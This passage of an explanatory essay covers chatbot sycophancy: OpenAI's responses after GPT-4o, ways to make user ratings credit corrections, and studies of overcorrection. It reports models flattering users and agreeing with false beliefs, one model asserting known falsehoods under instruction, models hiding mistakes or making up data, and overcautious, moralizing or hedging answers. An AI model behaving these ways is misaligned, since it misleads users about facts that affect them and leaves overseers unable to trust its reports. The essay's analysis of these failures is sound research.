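In August, OpenAI followed up on the promise about feedback in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". This is close to the distinction between immediate and hindsight ratings. But OpenAI didn't explain how it measured long-term usefulness or whether thumbs ratings were still a reward. It also said that it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly,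 as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, although the April version had done well on daily returns.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three days later, describes the most concrete change. The company gave GPT-5 prompts resembling real conversations, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward in training. This reward discouraged sycophancy directly, so the company no longer had to rely on the primary reward to outweigh users' preference for agreement.

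OpenAI tested the models for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The most important gap in the April tests was that they measured whether people liked the new version without measuring sycophancy.

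These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI alone, and the company called the A/B figures preliminary. It compared GPT-5 with a model already known for sycophancy. It also used a sycophancy score in both training and testing, which could repeat the mistake it had made with ratings. If the same kind of grader produced both scores and failed to recognize some forms of sycophancy, for example polite agreement with a false premise, GPT-5 could have learned them without the test detecting it. OpenAI hasn't said how different the two graders were.

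### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users objected. They found the new model cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It also made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI was again responding to what users liked, but this time it tested the change for sycophancy. Its internal tests showed no rise, according to a company notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

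According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees in October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman promised the same month to release a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

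OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train its default model to respond better to people in distress, and reported that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. It expanded its safety tests to cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, a problem that thumbs-up ratings would be especially unlikely to reveal.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were warmer and more creative because of feedback from GPT-4o's fans. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, a California judge had ordered the consolidation of 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users.

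Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% came to about 100,000 people. That figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. More than 20,000 people signed petitions opposing its removal or making related demands. One user credited the model with talking him out of suicide. Such loyalty complicates OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because many of these people still preferred GPT-4o after months of use. Some valued its warmth or its help with creative work, which needn't involve flattery. But someone who has come to depend on a chatbot's approval could also rate it highly after a year.

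Complaints about sycophancy continued after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* ("glaze" is slang for flatter) reported that some users thought ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, although the results of the reporter's own five tests did not match their complaints. Neither the complaints nor the five tests can show how often ChatGPT fails to correct a mistaken user.

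OpenAI has become more open about its models' failures in general. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in that same month OpenAI disclosed six cases in which models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future. Thumbs ratings would tend to miss these hidden failures too.

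## Ways to make user ratings give credit for corrections

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how. A company that wants its ratings to give credit for corrections can ask someone other than the user, ask a different question, or ask later. It can also reweight the ratings it already has, or limit what it uses them to decide. Companies already use versions of several of these methods, but there is little published evidence on whether any of them makes a chatbot better at correcting real users.

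### Asking someone other than the user

Companies already pay independent raters, who have no personal stake in the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes hiring crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between responses and test safety. Anthropic also trains the models toward the values in Claude's constitution, so the workers' choices aren't the only standard. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human preference data and users' chats with Gemini among the training material, but doesn't say who supplied the preferences.

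Having someone other than the user rate responses may not help if that person is asked the same question. Trained annotators supply the main reward for Meta's social chat characters, but Nie and colleagues report that the annotators rank responses by how engaging they are. An annotator with no stake in the conversation can still find agreement more engaging than correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose recruiting more representative raters and deliberately sampling a range of views. They point to Community Alignment, where raters chose a response that was more agreeable than all three alternatives only 5.3% of the time, partly because the four responses were often equally agreeable. The benefit of changing the raters remains untested.

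Independent raters need time and sources to check facts, and the raters in earlier experiments lacked one or the other. Experts would catch more errors but cost more. Independent raters also have to read private conversations, and they may not know relevant facts that the user knows, such as that the traveler has already applied for a new passport.

### Asking about more than satisfaction

A thumbs-down on the passport warning could mean that it was wrong, rude, too long or unwelcome. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a feedback form that separates such reasons for AI overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. Users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 opens a list of reasons for satisfaction to tick, and a lower rating opens a list of complaints. One person who had searched for a conference poster layout ticked "Too Verbose"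 but left "Not What I Wanted" blank. From this, the developer can tell that the answer should be shortened but keep the same content.

Asking users what they learned, or whether their work improved, looks like a more promising way to give credit for corrections than asking whether they trusted the answer. In the experiments by Ibrahim, by Bo, and by Naveed and Fain, the less agreeable assistants fared better against the more agreeable ones when people rated information or their own progress than when they rated emotional support or trust. However, no study has compared these questions directly as training signals.

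Asking users about accuracy doesn't help when they are sure of a mistaken belief. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked people to reconsider their ratings, 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings that changed went down, which suggests that people had often been too generous at first.

Longer forms will also put some users off. Meta avoids this by giving its structured questions to paid annotators. Annotators always check whether the response wrongly refused a request and whether it repeated a stock phrase, while the other questions change as new faults appear. A company could add a question about whether the response failed to correct a mistake, but the annotator would need to recognize the mistake.

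### Asking again later

A later rating can reflect facts that the user didn't have at first. One participant in Gebreegziabher's study confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. The study shows that companies could collect such revised opinions, but would miss many of them.

The second rating came about 44 hours after the first on average. Most conversations never got one, partly because the browser extension asked again only when it found a related email in Gmail. It looked for emails on the same topic and then compared their words with those of the earlier conversation:

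overlap = words in both / words in either

An email matched a conversation only if their word overlap exceeded 0.5. A booking confirmation with 100 distinct words could never match a conversation with 400, because the overlap would be at most 100/400, or 0.25. A better matching method would fix that, but some consequences don't produce an email. The extension also missed conversations in phone apps.

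Even a well-timed question can lead a user to credit the wrong answer. The traveler may have asked about passports, hotels and restaurants in one conversation, and in June may rate the trip as a whole. Gebreegziabher's extension reduces this problem by showing the original prompt and response again, but luck can still affect the rating. An airline agent might overlook the expiry date, making the bad advice seem fine, or a storm might cancel the flight of someone who renewed in time, who might then rate good advice poorly.

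People who reply may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a company asks 1,000 travelers about an answer two months after they received it, and 150 of the 200 who reply approve of it. Approval is 75% among those who replied, but among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If the company instead picked 200 travelers at random and sent reminders until 160 replied, the same 75% approval would mean that between 60% and 80% of all 200 approved. The smaller survey would be more informative, though it would cost more per person.

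Later ratings have two other drawbacks. First, matching answers to outcomes requires tracking what people do after they leave the chat. Gebreegziabher's team kept browsing records on the user's own computer and asked for permission to share only those from the period between the conversation and the email. Second, the wait is a problem for companies that release new versions every few months. Simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used for training, avoids the wait but depends on a model's predictions. No company appears to have published results from training a chatbot on real users' later ratings.

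### Reweighting by whether the user was right

A company can also correct for bias in the ratings it already has if it knows when agreement was justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting comparisons by how valid the user's claim is, what it is about, and how open the user is to disagreement, then rebalancing them before training. In Chatbot Arena, a response that agreed inappropriately won about 55% of the time against one that didn't. Counting each win for the other response 1.22 times (55/45) would remove that lead. Counting each one 2.85 times would teach the reward model a 70 to 30 preference against inappropriate agreement.

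Giving more weight to every comparison in which the user was wrong could backfire. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral and personal claims, so if those comparisons counted for more, the reward model would learn to favor agreement more strongly in those cases. Within the group of comparisons where the user was wrong, the company has to give more weight to those that corrections won than to those that agreement won, or have better-informed raters judge the pairs again.

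This method takes little work because an AI grader can sort the data, but the grader's mistakes affect the training. The Meta team's grader was somewhat too strict, so reweighting with it could teach a chatbot to challenge users too often. The team didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so this remains a proposal too. In the closest experiment, Blank's team swapped the preferred and rejected labels. The swap had a large effect, but those labels weren't user ratings.

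### Limiting what ratings can decide

Ratings can be useful even if a company never trains on them directly. Google (2026) describes asking users for feedback and monitoring usage logs and social media after launch to improve its products and detect misuse. Used this way, a thumbs-down can prompt someone to investigate without automatically making similar answers less likely. Reviewers would also need to check some answers with a thumbs-up, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain. Meta gives ratings a slightly larger role by using predicted thumbs-up to help rank candidate answers for training.

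A veto, which OpenAI promised after the April 2025 update, limits how much user ratings can influence a release. A version that leaves too many users' mistakes uncorrected can't be released, however much people like it. If a sycophancy score were only averaged with the ratings, a large enough gain in approval could outweigh a rise in sycophancy.

The protection depends on what the test covers and whether the company acts on the result. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow a system prompt instruction to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic released the model and disclosed the result. The test covered instructions in system prompts, not users' mistaken beliefs, but the case shows that a company can measure a fault without treating it as a reason to stop a release.

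Unlike changes to the ratings themselves, a veto can catch sycophancy from any source. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, better ratings would have come too late to prevent most of the sycophancy. The researchers therefore recommend checking the data at every stage, and they object to blaming users' preferences for sycophancy that may come from developers' choices of training data.

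### When most users are right

Penalizing all agreement is the simplest way to reduce sycophancy, but it can make a chatbot less accurate. Suppose users make 800 true claims and 200 false ones. Before the penalty, the chatbot agrees with 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, and disputes the rest. It is therefore right about 760 true claims and 120 false ones, for an accuracy of 88%.

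Suppose a blanket penalty divides the odds of agreement by six. Agreement with false claims falls from 40% to 10%, as intended. But agreement with true claims also falls, from 95% to 76%, because the odds drop from 19 to about 3.2. The chatbot corrects 60 more false claims but also disputes 152 more true ones.

| | True claims handled correctly (of 800) | False claims handled correctly (of 200) | Accuracy |
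|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 760 | 120 | 88% |
| Penalty on all agreement | 608 | 180 | 79% |
| Penalty only where a checker judges the claim false | 748 | 175 | 92% |

With these numbers, the blanket penalty improves accuracy only if fewer than about 61% of users' claims are true. The last row assumes a checker that is right 92% of the time about both kinds of claim. Even with those errors, the targeted penalty does better than the blanket penalty or no penalty.

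Some mistakes are worse than others, which accuracy doesn't measure. If an uncorrected false claim did more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a dispute over a true one (152/60), even the blanket penalty would reduce total harm. Missing a flight is probably more than 2.5 times as bad as having to double-check a valid passport. For most everyday claims, the difference is smaller.

### Measured overcorrection

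Real models show a similar tradeoff. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. The user stated a right or wrong belief, and the model answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The team then repeated the questions with an instruction not to agree with the user unless the facts supported the user's belief. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after adding the instruction.

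| Model | User wrong | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 51.7 → 54.4 | 57.0 → 55.9 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 56.1 → 63.3 | 71.0 → 64.4 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 47.4 → 47.3 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 54.8 → 51.6 | 63.9 → 57.2 |
| Doubao, no reasoning | 42.1 → 37.8 | 52.7 → 42.5 |
| Doubao, with reasoning | 63.0 → 58.5 | 73.1 → 69.5 |

The instruction lowered accuracy in all six settings when the user was right. When the user was wrong, it raised accuracy only for Qwen. If 80% of users were right, the instruction would lower Qwen's overall accuracy with reasoning from 68.0% to 64.2%. It would raise that accuracy only if fewer than about 52% of users were right.

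With the instruction, Qwen was about equally accurate whether the user was right (64.4%) or wrong (63.3%), and nearly as accurate when the user gave no opinion (61.3%). Its accuracy had become almost independent of the user's opinion, which removed the harm from wrong beliefs but also the help from right ones.

The other two models mostly became less certain. Without reasoning, Doubao answered "uncertain" to 47.3% of correct users, up from 31.8%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 15.5% to 10.2%. Only Qwen contradicted correct users more often than before. The instruction may have directly encouraged this caution, because it also called for an "uncertain" answer when the models lacked confidence or reliable information. For a traveler with a doubtful passport, "I'm not sure, check the entry rules" is much better than "yes, that's fine", but the accuracy scores count both as failures.

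Training a model can have larger side effects than giving it an instruction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between abandoning a right answer because the user objects without giving a reason and replacing a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. They used comparisons to train four small open models to keep right answers, then tested both behaviors on four sets of questions.

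The clearest failure occurred with Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset. The rate at which it gave in to unsupported objections fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when given evidence also fell, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own claim. A travel chatbot with this fault might keep repeating the six-month rule after the traveler pasted in an official notice that the rule had changed.

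The main aim of the training was to make models give in less often, and it succeeded in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also became less responsive to at least one form of evidence, though sometimes by only a point or two. The other four combinations were all Qwen3 8B, which gave in more often after training.

When Ma and colleagues trained the models on both goals together, Llama still gave in less on the fact-checking dataset, by 26.4 points, and became slightly better at using evidence. But joint training did not improve both behaviors in seven of the 16 combinations. The team found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may explain why one is hard to suppress without the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites a similar finding, that suppressing an internal direction for sycophancy also reduces agreement with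 users who are right.

Another approach is to reward correct answers rather than disagreement itself. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, warn that earlier fixes often made models reject true statements or stubbornly defend wrong ones. Their method rewards each reasoning step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer, so a model gets no reward for contradicting a user who is right. The method needs training questions with known answers, which rules out much of the personal advice people ask for.

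Anthropic measures one form of overcorrection, "wet blanket" responses, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these responses. A veto based only on a sycophancy test would favor such a change, however far it went. Testing the same version with users who are right, or who have a reasonable plan, would show when the change had gone too far.

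### Who decides what is good for the user

Discounting ratings can be paternalistic. People who press thumbs-up have told the company what they want, and a company that overrides them puts its own judgment ahead of theirs. It may also do so for reasons that have little to do with users' interests. For example, a chatbot that hedges everything is less likely to get its maker sued, and the company could describe that caution as resistance to sycophancy.

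Sharma and colleagues documented high ratings for conversations that could mislead people, but they also argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgments for the user's risks disempowering them, even when this is well intended. They distinguish this disempowerment from simply relying on an AI. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but can still get where they want to go. The high ratings may partly reflect a real and lasting wish to hand over some decisions.

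A later rating does not necessarily reflect the user's true opinion, because a person can regret a good decision that turned out badly. Gebreegziabher and colleagues deliberately treat neither of their two ratings as the correct one.

The objection is weakest when the user is wrong about a fact that matters to their own goal. The traveler wants to get to Bali, and the warning helps them do that while leaving the decision to them. Withholding the warning because they might dislike it would be more paternalistic, since the chatbot would be deciding that the traveler was better off not knowing. A company can therefore give facts priority over ratings without claiming to know what its users should want.

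The objection is much stronger for tone, taste and personal values, where the user's reaction is often the best evidence available. Many requests involve both facts and values. If someone planning to quit a job and write a novel has misread their pension rules, the chatbot should correct them even if that loses it a thumbs-up. The user should decide whether the novel is worth the risk, and a thumbs-down is fair if the chatbot lectures them about it.
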